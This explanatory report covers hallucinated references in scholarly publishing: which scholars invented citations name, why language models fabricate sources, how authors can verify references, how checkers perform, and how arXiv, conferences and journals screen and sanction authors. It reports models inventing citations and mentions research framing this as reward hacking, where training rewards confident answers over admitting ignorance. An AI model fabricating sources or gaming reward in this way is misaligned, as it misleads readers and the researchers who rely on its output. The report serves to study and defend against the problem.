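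People credited in invented references may never find out. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes one scholar who did, Sarah S. Richardson. The editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to her on 31 March about a hallucinated citation involving her work. Richardson had seen such citations in her students' assignments but was surprised to be named in one.

Other credited names don't refer to any particular person. Language models tend to reuse a few names for fictional people, and Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports that researchers called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen have been appearing in the academic record. *The Ghost Couple* (2026), a study of such names, found the same pair presented as volcano experts on a Spanish-language education site and as therapists in an audio drama.

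### Linking names to researchers

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know how often invented references name real scholars, and which scholars they name. They started with references that print authors' full first and last names, since "J. Smith" could refer to many people. For each name, they collected every paper listed under it in Semantic Scholar. Many full names also belong to several people, so they kept only papers on subjects close to that of the citing paper.

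They measured closeness with SPECTER2, a program that turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers called an embedding. Papers on similar subjects get similar numbers, so the distance between two lists indicates how far apart the subjects are. The team set a limit of 11.5 and counted an author as identified if at least one of that author's papers fell within it. If an article on volcanoes cited a Marcus Chen, a Marcus Chen who writes about heart surgery would not count as a match. Limits of 11 and 12 gave similar results.

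The researchers compared the names in hallucinated references with those in matched references from other papers. These other papers came from the same month and subfield, had the same number of references, and had no unmatched references. Names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher. The people they did match had 68.8% more publications than those named in the matched references, and were also more highly cited.

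Some of the unmatched names behind the lower match rate may be distorted real names rather than pure inventions. One faulty reference in the audit by Denny and colleagues lists a "Stuart MacNeil", apparently a garbled version of a well-known scholar's name. A search like the one Zhao's team used could miss the scholar and leave the name unmatched.

The 68.8% figure has a more serious weakness. The search collects papers by name, so if three people called Wei Zhang work on machine learning, it may combine their publications into one very productive researcher. The subject filter removes Wei Zhangs in other fields but not these three. A language model that makes up an author may well choose a common name, so this error could affect invented references more than real ones and make the people they credit seem more prolific than they are. The team could test this by repeating the comparison with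 rare names only.

Experiments with language models make it plausible that prominent scholars really are named more often. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked three models who wrote each of 9,108 real papers. The error rate was above 98% with every model for papers with no more than two citations, and between 17% and 36% for the most cited papers. A model that can recall mainly who wrote famous papers will tend to use those names when it has to supply some. The models could not search the web or decline to answer, so the error rates would be lower in ordinary use.

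Zhao and colleagues also report that hallucinated references list fewer authors than real ones, and that their last authors are less clearly senior to their first authors. The experiment by Zhong and colleagues may help explain both differences. It found that models give an average of 2.5 names for papers with one author and about ten for papers with 11 or more. Invented author lists may therefore miss the very large teams that raise the average for real papers. They may also combine plausible names without putting a junior author first and a senior one last, as real papers usually do.

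### Male names

Among authors matched to real researchers, the share with male names was 6.4 percentage points higher in hallucinated references than in ordinary ones. The team classified the names with nomquamgender, a free program based on records from more than 150 countries. It gives the probability that a name is female, and the team counted names below 0.5 as male.

That cutoff treats a name with a probability of 0.49 the same as one with 0.01. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, and it is hard to infer gender from many Chinese given names once they are written in Latin letters. It is also impossible to tell from a name how a particular person identifies. These problems matter less when comparing large groups, because the program makes the same mistakes in both, but they could still bias the result if the names in invented references came from a different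 mix of countries.

Zhong and colleagues sorted surnames into 12 ethnic categories, an equally rough method, and found that the models' false names had nearly the same mix as real authors' names. Chinese names, for example, made up 17.3% of the false names and 16.2% of the real ones. They found a larger skew only when they counted each distinct name once, with English and other Western names about 1.5 times as common as expected. Zhao's comparison is based on how often names appear, so differences in origin probably explain little of the 6.4 points.

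Prominence could explain much more, because the most published researchers in many fields are disproportionately men, so a model that favours famous names will also favour male ones. The team's regression adjusts for subject category and time but not for an author's publication record, so it can't show whether a model would choose a man over an equally prominent woman. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which models generated reference lists, and reports that gender bias was weaker than in human citations, or even slightly corrected. The 6.4 points are evidence that invented references name men more often, but not that language models add a gender preference of their own.

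### Real references in the same papers

Zhao and colleagues found that the real works cited alongside hallucinated ones show largely the same tilt towards prolific, highly cited and male-named authors. This could affect careers more than the fakes do, because most databases count citations only to works that exist.

An obvious explanation is that the authors got some of the real references from a language model too. Models favour well-known work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that the real works they suggested had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for the fields concerned. The preference was weakest in the two models that invented the most references, so inventing references and favouring famous works don't necessarily go together.

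*Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that models generally chose papers cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as the ones human authors chose. The difference was much smaller for citations that contrast a paper with earlier work, and two of the models chose less-cited papers than people did for this purpose.

The evidence from published papers is less direct, because nobody knows which of their real references came from a chatbot. Authors who cite invented works tend to be less established, and newcomers to a field may cite its best-known names whether or not they use AI. The comparison papers were in the same subfield and had the same number of references, but their authors could have been much more experienced. A better test would compare the same authors' reference lists from before and after they began using language models.

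## How invented references enter a manuscript and how an author can catch them

An author can cite a nonexistent work without knowing it. A chatbot may invent a source when the author asks for one, or add one while it polishes the text or formats the reference list. Authors also copy references from websites and other papers, along with any mistakes in them.

### Asking a chatbot for sources

A language model that cannot look papers up writes a reference the way it writes everything else, by choosing one likely piece of text after another. The details of a famous paper appear many times in the training data, so the likely text is usually right. If the paper is obscure, or no paper fits the request, the model may combine a real researcher's name with a typical title and a suitable journal.

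The models' mistakes fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues sorted the references from their 13 models by year and found that 28% of those dated 2000 were invented, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Many papers from 2025 were too new to be in the training data. When the team repeated a request, the models also repeated real references more often than invented ones.

A model with a gap in its training data could admit that it doesn't know the answer. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes its failure to do so partly to a later stage of training, in which developers adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers. This can penalise "I don't know" and reward a confident, well-written reply. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests that citations are especially prone to this problem. Looking up references takes a lot of work,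 and if nobody does it during training, a fake earns as much reward as a real one.

The best-known experiments used models that are now old. In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found that GPT-4o had invented nearly 20% of its references overall, and that the share varied a lot by topic. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the rate was 6% for major depressive disorder and 28% to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the GPT-4o experiment was published in November 2025.

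The largest test of newer models comes from the leader of the *Lancet* audit. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. It then checked each suggested title against the four databases used in the audit.

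Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a work that the researchers couldn't find. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the answers it did give were invented. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses, but every detail was right in only 48.1%. Across all the models, the most common error in references to real papers was in the author list, where typically the first author was correct and the coauthors were made up.

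This was a hard test. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was itself fake, so a suitable real paper may have been hard to find. The models also ranged from the strongest available to very small ones, and the smallest model from each developer did worst. The rates are good evidence that models still often invent references when they can't search, but an author can't use them to predict how many references in an ordinary chat will be false.

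Newer models do not always invent fewer references. In the audit of ten models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, GPT-5-mini invented 11% of its references, compared with 45% for the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 57%, compared with 49% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. The reasoning setting also matters. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) had the model suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 papers, without search, and more of them could be verified when the model spent longer reasoning.

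### References that appear or change during editing

An AI tool can insert a fake reference even when an author only asks it to polish the text. Topaz has said he was using an AI chat tool this way on a commentary for a journal. He knew that such tools hallucinate, so he checked all the citations, but the journal's editor questioned one that turned out to be a fake the tool had inserted. By then it had passed several layers of peer review, he told CBS News. He doesn't explain why his own check missed it. The tool may have added it in a later round of polishing, after he had checked.

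Models don't add references to every kind of text. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* asked the ten models 3,030 questions on scholarly topics without requesting sources, and no answer contained a formal citation. But a manuscript already contains many citations, and a model that rewrites it may continue the pattern by adding more.

Formatting references carries a similar risk, because the model writes out every entry again. Naddaf and Quill warn that it may rephrase titles, change DOIs or add made-up references without the author noticing. Xu and colleagues surveyed computer scientists, and of the 75 who used AI tools, 23 had used them to format references, 23 to discover papers, and 15 to fill a gap where they needed a citation.

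In the same survey, 39 of 94 respondents (41.5%) said they had pasted a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking it, 13 of them often and 26 rarely. BibTeX is the text format in which LaTeX users store their references, and many websites offer entries to copy. The team had received 97 responses and dropped three for inconsistent answers. The 41.5% is widely repeated as the share of researchers who paste BibTeX unchecked, but it includes anyone who had ever done so. The habit is therefore less common than 41.5%, at least among people willing to answer a survey about it.

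Pasting references spreads existing mistakes. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cite "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real paper is called "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". They traced the wrong title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions. A reference invented by a chatbot can spread the same way once it appears in a published paper.

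### Tools that look references up

Software can prevent most inventions by searching for papers before the model writes. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and search tools for researchers such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit use it. Retrieval alone isn't enough, because the model could ignore the papers it receives and cite something from memory. In an article on these tools, Tay describes how ordinary code can close that gap:

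1. The system searches an index of real papers and gives each result a label, such as R1 or R2.
2. The model drafts an answer and puts these labels where the citations belong.
3. A script compares every label in the draft with the list of results. If a label isn't on the list, the model has to try again.
4. The script, not the model, replaces the labels with full references from the index.

The last step is as important as the check. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still corrupt a record while processing it. If the model writes only a label such as "R1", it cannot change an author or a DOI.

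A reference from such a system can still be wrong. The index may contain an incorrect title or year, or a record of a fake paper. The model may also attach R1 to a statement that came from R2, or misread R1, and the script will accept either mistake because the label is on the list.

Tay tested this on 100 references, 50 each from Consensus and Undermind. An automatic checker matched 93 with confidence, although 14 of those had small errors such as a different year. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but Tay looked them up by hand and found that all were real works. Three had no DOI, for example, and one export had shortened the title "Cite Unseen" to "Unseen". None of the 100 references was fake, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.7% (the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval).

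An author can apply the same principle to a collection of papers already on file. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a writing system, let two models cite only the papers they were given and told them to leave a placeholder where those papers didn't cover the subject. None of the 168 different citations in the models' drafts was invented.

General chatbots can now search the web too, and this helps a great deal, though their makers don't always publish what checks follow the search. Several tests used "deep research" modes, in which a model searches and reads for some time before it writes a report:

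- *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) ran each agent five times on a question about calcium binding. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two others cited no invented works, though even the best agent missed about half of the references that experts had chosen.
- *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) checked 641 references from models of mid-2025. Only 3% were invented, and none of those came from ChatGPT Deep Research. Another 64% were real papers with at least one wrong detail.
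- *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* checked web addresses instead of titles, and found that between 3.0% and 13.3% were made up, depending on the model. A false address can belong to a real work, so these rates aren't comparable with the others.

AI tools seem more likely to invent references when asked for long lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested several tools on cardiology topics and found no invented references in lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh reference and nine on one new and broad topic.

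When a model can search the web, wrong details become the main problem. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, on 931 real papers. Each model was given a paper's title and first author and asked for a BibTeX entry. The models invented only 1.8% of the individual details, such as page numbers, but each entry has several details, and only 50.9% of entries were fully correct. The models got 92.7% of the details right for well-known papers but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

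Rao and Callison-Burch then fetched each paper's record from a bibliographic database and had the models correct their entries against it, which raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3%. An author can get the same benefit without a model by exporting the entry from the publisher's page.

### Why the count rose while models improved

Zhao and colleagues found invented references still increasing in August 2025, although GPT-4 had already invented far fewer than GPT-3.5. The two findings are compatible, because the number of fakes in the literature also depends on how many references authors take from models and how many of the fakes they catch. Suppose authors took 1% of their references from a chatbot that invented 20% of them, and caught none. Then 0.2% of all references would be fake. If the next model invented only 10%, but authors took 5% of their references from it, the share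 would rise to 0.5%. (These figures are made up.)

The counts of published papers provide very little evidence about the models released in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, in the last month of the study's data, so nearly all the papers in the study date from before its release. Even the papers that Topaz's team counted in early 2026 had mostly gone to journals in the second half of 2025, given the usual publishing delay.

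Newer models may also cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer Chinese models on research-level mathematics. The share of references that were fake rose in two pairs, stayed level in one and fell in the other. But the newer models cited so much more that the number of fake references per answer grew in all four pairs, several-fold in three. The paper conjectures that newer models cite more because they are trained to search and cite what they find, and may keep citing when they have no search tool. If so, turning off search could be riskier with a newer model than with an older one.

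Many authors also use something weaker than the best model with search turned on, and turning on a search setting may not help much. When Xu and colleagues turned on search and step-by-step reasoning through a third-party service, the average rate of invented references rose from 52.7% to 54.8%. They caution that the service's settings may not have activated each company's full search tools. An author using a similar service could easily assume that full search was on when it wasn't.

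### Checking a reference by hand

The checks below are listed with the quickest first. *Nature*'s reporters followed a similar order when they examined suspicious papers. They started with the link, then searched the web, and finally looked in the journal's archive.

1. Follow the DOI, or look up the PMID in PubMed. A false identifier may lead nowhere or to an unrelated paper. One model in the test by Topaz and colleagues gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the PMID of an orthodontics paper.
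2. Compare the title and the whole author list with the page that opens. Checking only the first author isn't enough, because that is the name models most often get right.
3. If the identifier is missing or wrong, search for the title in quotation marks, then without them. Open the result and make sure it is the work itself. A paper that cites the title, or a Google Scholar entry marked "[citation]", doesn't count.
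4. If that fails, go to the journal's website and find the volume and pages given in the reference. For a conference paper, look through the list of papers for that year.
5. Open the work and find the passage that supports the sentence. This applies to every reference, including those that passed the first check.

The fourth step can settle cases that a search engine leaves open. Xu and colleagues found a reference to a 2018 article on using heat maps to detect hardware Trojans (malicious changes to a computer chip), attributed to "Zhao et al." in *Computer Applications in Engineering Education*. Google Scholar listed it, but only because other papers had cited it. The journal's archive had no such article, and the volume and page numbers didn't match what the journal had published that year.

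Authors probably skip the fifth step most often. In the survey, 48 of 84 authors said they always confirm that a cited paper contains the claim, but the true number is probably lower. Of the same 84, 38 said they would cite a paper from its title or abstract if they couldn't get the full text.

The check should come after the last use of an AI tool, or an author may repeat Topaz's experience. An author can also save the reference list before each round of polishing and compare it with the list afterwards. Any new or changed entry needs checking.

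Asking another chatbot whether a reference is real is unreliable. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and the models judged only 38% correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate model, ERNIE, identified all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones. These were 2025 models, and it is again unclear whether their search was switched on, so current chatbots with working search may do better.

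### When a search finds nothing

A failed search doesn't prove that a work doesn't exist. *Citing Less Critically* includes a check of 100 titles from GPT-5.1 that had no match in a research database. Of these, 28 were invented, 21 were real works that the matching had missed, and 51 were real works under an inaccurate title. For the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, 73 of 100 were invented. Another AI model with web search did the sorting, so the numbers are approximate. With newer models, then, an unmatched title is more often an inaccurate version of a real one.

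People also distort titles. Xu and colleagues could not find "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", by Kenny and Keane, in Google Scholar or in DBLP, a computer-science database. After a long search, they found a paper by Kenny and Keane from the same conference, with a title that begins "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning". The citing authors had shortened and reworded the title. When a title search fails, a good next step is to search for the authors' names together with the conference.

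A failed search is stronger evidence against a reference when the work should be in a complete online archive. If the reference names a journal with such an archive, and other articles occupy the pages it gives, the reference is false in at least that respect. If no paper by those authors turns up under another title either, the work almost certainly doesn't exist. For old print-only works and regional journals, a failed search is much weaker evidence. Denny and colleagues called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches by hand had failed and it contained details they could show to be false. That is a sensible standard for accusing someone else, and a reader who can't meet it can still ask the citing author for a copy.

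Authors can be stricter with their own manuscripts, because they don't need to prove that a reference was invented before deleting it. An author who has never seen the work and can't find it should delete the reference. An author who has a printed copy can keep the reference and add details that help readers find it. Deleting a reference leaves its claim without support, and the claim may be as unreliable as the source. The author then has to find a real work that supports the claim or delete the claim too.

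### What automatic checkers add

Several free programs compare a whole reference list with research databases. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references. The table shows each program's recall, false-alarm rate (the share of good references flagged) and precision (the share of flags that were correct), calculated from their counts.

| Program | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
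|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, and nearly half of its flags were correct. But almost a third of the references in this test were problematic, which is far more than in ordinary papers. Precision depends heavily on that share:

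precision = r · q / [r · q + f · (1 − q)]

Here r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and q is the share of references that are bad.

Suppose someone runs RefChecker on 10,000 references from arXiv papers and 0.39% of them are invented, which was the excess rate for August 2025. The program would flag about 38 of the 39 invented references. It would also flag 51% of the other 9,961, or about 5,050 real references. Only 0.7% of its roughly 5,090 flags would be for invented references. That share would also be below 1% for the other four programs.

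The example makes the programs look somewhat worse than they are. The 33 problematic references included lesser faults, while the 0.39% covers only works that don't exist, so in a real list some of the remaining flags would identify errors worth correcting. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. With only 71 good references, its 95% interval runs from 39% to 62%. Some of the false alarms occurred because programs misread PDFs, which an author who has the original reference file can avoid. But even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, only 7% of the flags would be correct.

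A pass is more informative than a flag. In the same example, RefChecker would clear about 4,900 references, and only one or so would be invented. That estimate is rough because it rests on a single missed reference in the test, but it suggests that an author short of time should start with the flagged entries. On a list of 40 references, 20 might be flagged, which is few enough to look up by hand. False alarms are a much bigger problem for a journal or conference that screens thousands of papers.

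Unlike an outside checker, an author also knows where the references came from. If a chatbot without search supplied the list and invented a fifth of it, about one RefChecker flag in three would mark an invented reference, but nearly every flag would be a false alarm if the author had exported every entry from publishers' websites.

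## Screening by repositories, conferences and journals

Moderators, editors and reviewers can catch invented references that authors miss, but most got past them in the period that Zhao and colleagues studied. Several conferences and publishers have since begun to check reference lists with software, and an author can now lose an accepted paper or a year's access to arXiv over a single fake reference.

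### What arXiv's moderators stopped

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected between January 2022 and August 2025, with about 1.06 million references, and searched for the cited works. By August 2025, the excess rate in these submissions had reached 2.2%. The team reports that this is 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers, but it is 5.6 times the 0.39% they report for arXiv in that month. The 4.5 figure may cover a longer period.

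They also estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references passed moderation and appeared on arXiv. Rejected submissions had a much higher rate of nonexistent references, but there were far fewer of these submissions. The table shows estimates for August 2025 if the 78.8% applied to that month. The numbers of references in rejected submissions are calculated from that percentage.

| Submissions | References | Excess rate | Hallucinated references |
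|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | about 860,000 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| Rejected | about 41,000 | 2.2% | about 900 |

About 1,200 rejected submissions of average length would contain 41,000 references. The dataset averages about 700 rejected submissions a month, but rejections rose over the period, so 1,200 is believable. On these figures, the rejected submissions contained less than 5% of all references but 21% of the hallucinated ones.

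arXiv's moderation was never designed to read reference lists. The team describe two routes to rejection in their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. A volunteer moderator may notice something suspicious in a title or abstract and open the PDF to see whether the paper belongs on arXiv. Alternatively, software flags a submission for features such as an odd bibliography or text that looks like bullet points, and a moderator examines it more closely. Neither route normally involves looking up the cited works. Moderators stopped a fifth of the fakes mainly because invented references tend to come in papers with other faults.

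The 2.2% rate for rejected submissions is less certain than the rate for accepted papers. The data on rejected submissions start in January 2022, less than a year before ChatGPT, and arXiv has rejected a growing share of submissions since then. If the papers it now rejects cite more works that are real but obscure than those it rejected in 2022, the 2.2% is too high and moderators stopped fewer than 21% of the fakes.

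### From preprint to journal

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references in a set of bioRxiv preprints were still there after journal review and publication. They took the 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references and a published version they could check in PubMed Central. They searched for the published versions' references in the same way as the preprints', then compared the reference titles in the two versions of each paper. The estimate allows for unmatched references that were probably real.

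The other 14.7% of the fake references may have disappeared in ordinary revision, when authors cut and replace references, without reviewers or editors catching them. If authors also dropped about 15% of their genuine references, there would be no sign that anyone had removed the fakes on purpose.

The 2,241 papers were also all accepted by a journal or conference. If an editor rejected a manuscript because of its references and nobody else published it, it isn't in the sample. The 85.3% therefore measures how often fake references remain in papers that get published. The number of affected papers that journals turn away is unknown.

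*Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal, published an article on the psychological effects of bowel surgery in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist, according to Retraction Watch. Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian, discovered this when she looked for the references after a colleague couldn't find two of them.

Publication in a respected journal offers only limited protection against hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues ranked biomedical journals by hit rate, the share of a journal's papers in the top 10% by citations for their field and year, and divided them into ten groups. The lowest group had a markedly higher rate of hallucinated references than the rest, and the highest group had a markedly lower one. Across the eight groups in between, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

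Large teams have fewer invented references, and leading biomedical journals may have a low rate mainly because they publish more of these teams' papers, rather than because of checking. Comparing papers by teams of the same size would help to separate the two explanations.

### Ten times as many flags in submissions

Grounded AI's experience seems to contradict the bioRxiv result. Its co-founder, Joe Shockman, told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many problematic references when publishers use it on submissions as when it analyses published work. Naddaf and Quill take this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion of problematic references before publication.

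Both findings can be true if journals keep out invented references mainly by rejecting the papers that contain them, and seldom remove them from the papers they accept. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts containing 1,000 invented references, and accepts 300 of the manuscripts. For the average to fall tenfold, from 1 per paper to 0.1, the published papers can contain only 30 invented references. If 85.3% of those in accepted papers survive to publication, the 300 accepted manuscripts had about 35 when they were submitted, and the 700 rejected ones had the other 965. The rejected manuscripts would then have averaged about 12 times as many invented references as the accepted ones.

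At arXiv, the rate in rejected submissions was only about five times the rate in accepted papers. Journals may well select more strongly, because they reject more papers and some editors look up references. But there are other reasons to expect fewer flags after publication:

- The software also flags wrong DOIs and journal names, which copy editors often correct.
- Publishers may have run their pilots on journals where they already suspected a problem.
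- Invented references were becoming more common, so recent submissions would contain more of them than papers already published.
- Authors send rejected manuscripts elsewhere, so the same fake can be flagged at several journals.

Resubmission also means a fake stopped by one journal may still be published by another. Retraction Watch reported that *World of Media* published a paper with hardly any changes after another journal had rejected it for its use of AI. The high rate in the lowest-ranked tenth of journals would fit this pattern. The tenfold difference is therefore reasonable evidence that publishers turn away many affected manuscripts, but it doesn't mean they keep nine in ten fakes out of print. The figure also comes from a company that sells the software.

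### Checks at conferences and publishers

Most of the screening with published numbers is recent, and much of it is in computer science. The detection company GPTZero checked more than 700,000 references in submissions to the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large AI conference. According to Naddaf and Quill, its software flagged 9,000 of them, or 1.3%, for human review. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. The programme chairs rejected any in which they found hallucinated references, but declined to say how many.

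That is an average of nine flags per manuscript, while audits with confirmed cases found between one and about three bad references per affected paper. Many of the flags may have been false alarms, concentrated in papers whose reference lists the software misread. ICLR's policy on AI-written papers allowed for such errors. Detection software could suggest which papers to examine, but the organisers would act only if an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers) found concrete evidence.

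Reviewers for the 2026 meeting of ACL, the main computational-linguistics conference, spotted many nonexistent references, and the organisers rejected those submissions. They then ran software on the final versions of accepted papers, which no longer had to be anonymous, and senior organisers checked everything it flagged. According to ACL, more than 100 accepted papers cited works that did not exist. The chairs rejected them, while acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans. They later added that the papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

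One of those chairs, David Jurgens, also wrote HalRef, the program with the most false alarms in the test by Badalova and Mayr. The ACL statement doesn't name the software the organisers used, but with any of the five programs in that test, they would have rejected many papers that had no hallucinated citations if nobody had checked the flags.

EMNLP, another computational-linguistics conference, had the highest rate in the audit by Sakai's team. GPTZero announced that its software would check every reference in every paper submitted to the 2026 meeting, and that senior organisers would verify the references it flagged.

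Journal publishers run similar checks but gave Naddaf and Quill fewer details about them. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, runs Grounded AI's software on submissions to all the journals it owns. Frontiers uses its own AI tool, which flags possible reference problems in around 5% of manuscripts. The share with invented references must be lower, because the tool also flags references to irrelevant or retracted work, and some of its flags turn out to be wrong.

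The highest figure comes from Alison Johnston, a political scientist who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*. She rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Johnston uses iThenticate, a plagiarism detection program, to find references that match published bibliographies only partly or in unusual ways, and then checks the suspicious ones by hand. Her figure covers one journal in one month, so it can't represent journals in general, but it fits the finding by Zhao's team that social science has the highest rate of any field they studied.

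### arXiv's one-year ban and other sanctions

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer-science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Tay points out that he announced it in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. Dietterich also described the policy in an interview with *Nature*.

The ban applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation", as quoted by 404 Media. Dietterich's examples of such evidence were hallucinated references and chatbot comments left in the text, such as an offer to make further changes. After the one-year ban, he wrote, arXiv will take an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. According to Analytics Insight, a moderator must flag the problem and a section chair must confirm the evidence before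 arXiv imposes the ban, and the author can appeal.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat milder version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year. The peer-review requirement then applies in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and usually ends after three accepted papers. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can file complaints about posted papers.

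Sigurðsson also said that arXiv normally holds all coauthors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. If one member of a large physics collaboration posted a bad paper, arXiv would leave the main penalty to the collaboration and might also suspend that member, but it would not suspend the thousands of others.

CERN Courier describes the ban as enforcement of existing rules. It still raises the risk for authors, because a first offence is now enough for a ban. It is unclear how often arXiv imposes it, as Sigurðsson gave no number of suspensions.

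Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted arXiv could police it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. The estimates for August 2025 support that doubt. If each affected paper had about three fakes, arXiv posted about 1,100 affected papers that month, and moderators would have had to find the fakes among some 860,000 references. Better software would help, but Sigurðsson said detection tools take a lot of work to test and soon go out of date as AI changes and authors adapt.

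arXiv has also tried to reduce the number of papers its moderators have to read. Gault (2026) lists the steps. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science, and in January 2026 it began to require an endorsement from an established author for every newcomer. Since 1 October it has limited each author to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls that limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. September had brought 40,363 submissions, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and nearly 9,000 requests for support.

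arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, with the limit in force, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may still free some of the moderators' time, because Dietterich says that a small proportion of authors submit many of the low-quality papers. It doesn't stop an author who submits one paper a year from including an invented reference.

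Other organisations have chosen different triggers and penalties.

| Organisation | What triggers a penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Clear evidence of unchecked AI output | One-year ban, often followed by a peer-review requirement |
| ICLR 2026 | Hallucinated references | Rejection |
| ACL 2026 | Nonexistent works, whoever invented them | Rejection, even after acceptance |
| EMNLP 2026 | Any reference that organisers cannot verify | Possible rejection, and possible exclusion of all authors from the 2026 and 2027 meetings |
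| *Review of International Political Economy* | Fake references | Rejection, with no resubmission |
| Springer Nature | Hallucinated references | Withdrawal of the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | Hallucinated references | Rejection or revision, depending on how serious the problem is |

Under the wording of its policy, arXiv has to show that a language model was involved, which a nonexistent reference alone can't prove. ACL avoids this difficulty by asking only whether the cited work exists. EMNLP's wording is the broadest because it covers references that can't be verified, which could include real works that exist only in print.

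### Rejecting a paper or letting its authors correct it

ACL's chairs argue that authors vouch for every work they cite, and that letting software invent a reference is as unacceptable as inventing one themselves. Dietterich argues that if the authors didn't check what a language model wrote, readers "can't trust anything in the paper".

The arXiv data give this argument some support. In the August figures above, about 21% of hallucinated references were in submissions that moderators rejected, compared with less than 5% of all references. Moderators mostly hadn't looked up the references, so their rejections are fairly independent evidence of other problems. But nearly four-fifths of the hallucinated references were in papers that moderators accepted, and reviewers judged more than 100 ACL papers containing them good enough to publish. An invented reference is a reason to read the rest of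 a paper more carefully, but it is weak evidence that the results are wrong.

Deterrence is a better argument for strictness. Screening misses many fakes, and if authors who are caught are only asked to fix the reference, they have little reason to check their lists before submitting. Checking a list takes an author perhaps an hour or two, while an editor has to do it for every manuscript.

The opposing argument is that the penalty can be out of proportion to the fault. The NeurIPS organisers faced this question when an outside analysis found invented references, usually just one or two per paper, in 53 accepted papers. A post on a statistics blog, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), asks whether the organisers should retract such papers or let the authors correct them, and takes the NeurIPS board's statement as a sign that they were unsure. Rejection also punishes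 coauthors who did not work on the reference list. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors have shown where an error arose, for instance in a translation tool, and that the rest of their paper was reliable. He said the references more often reflect broader problems.

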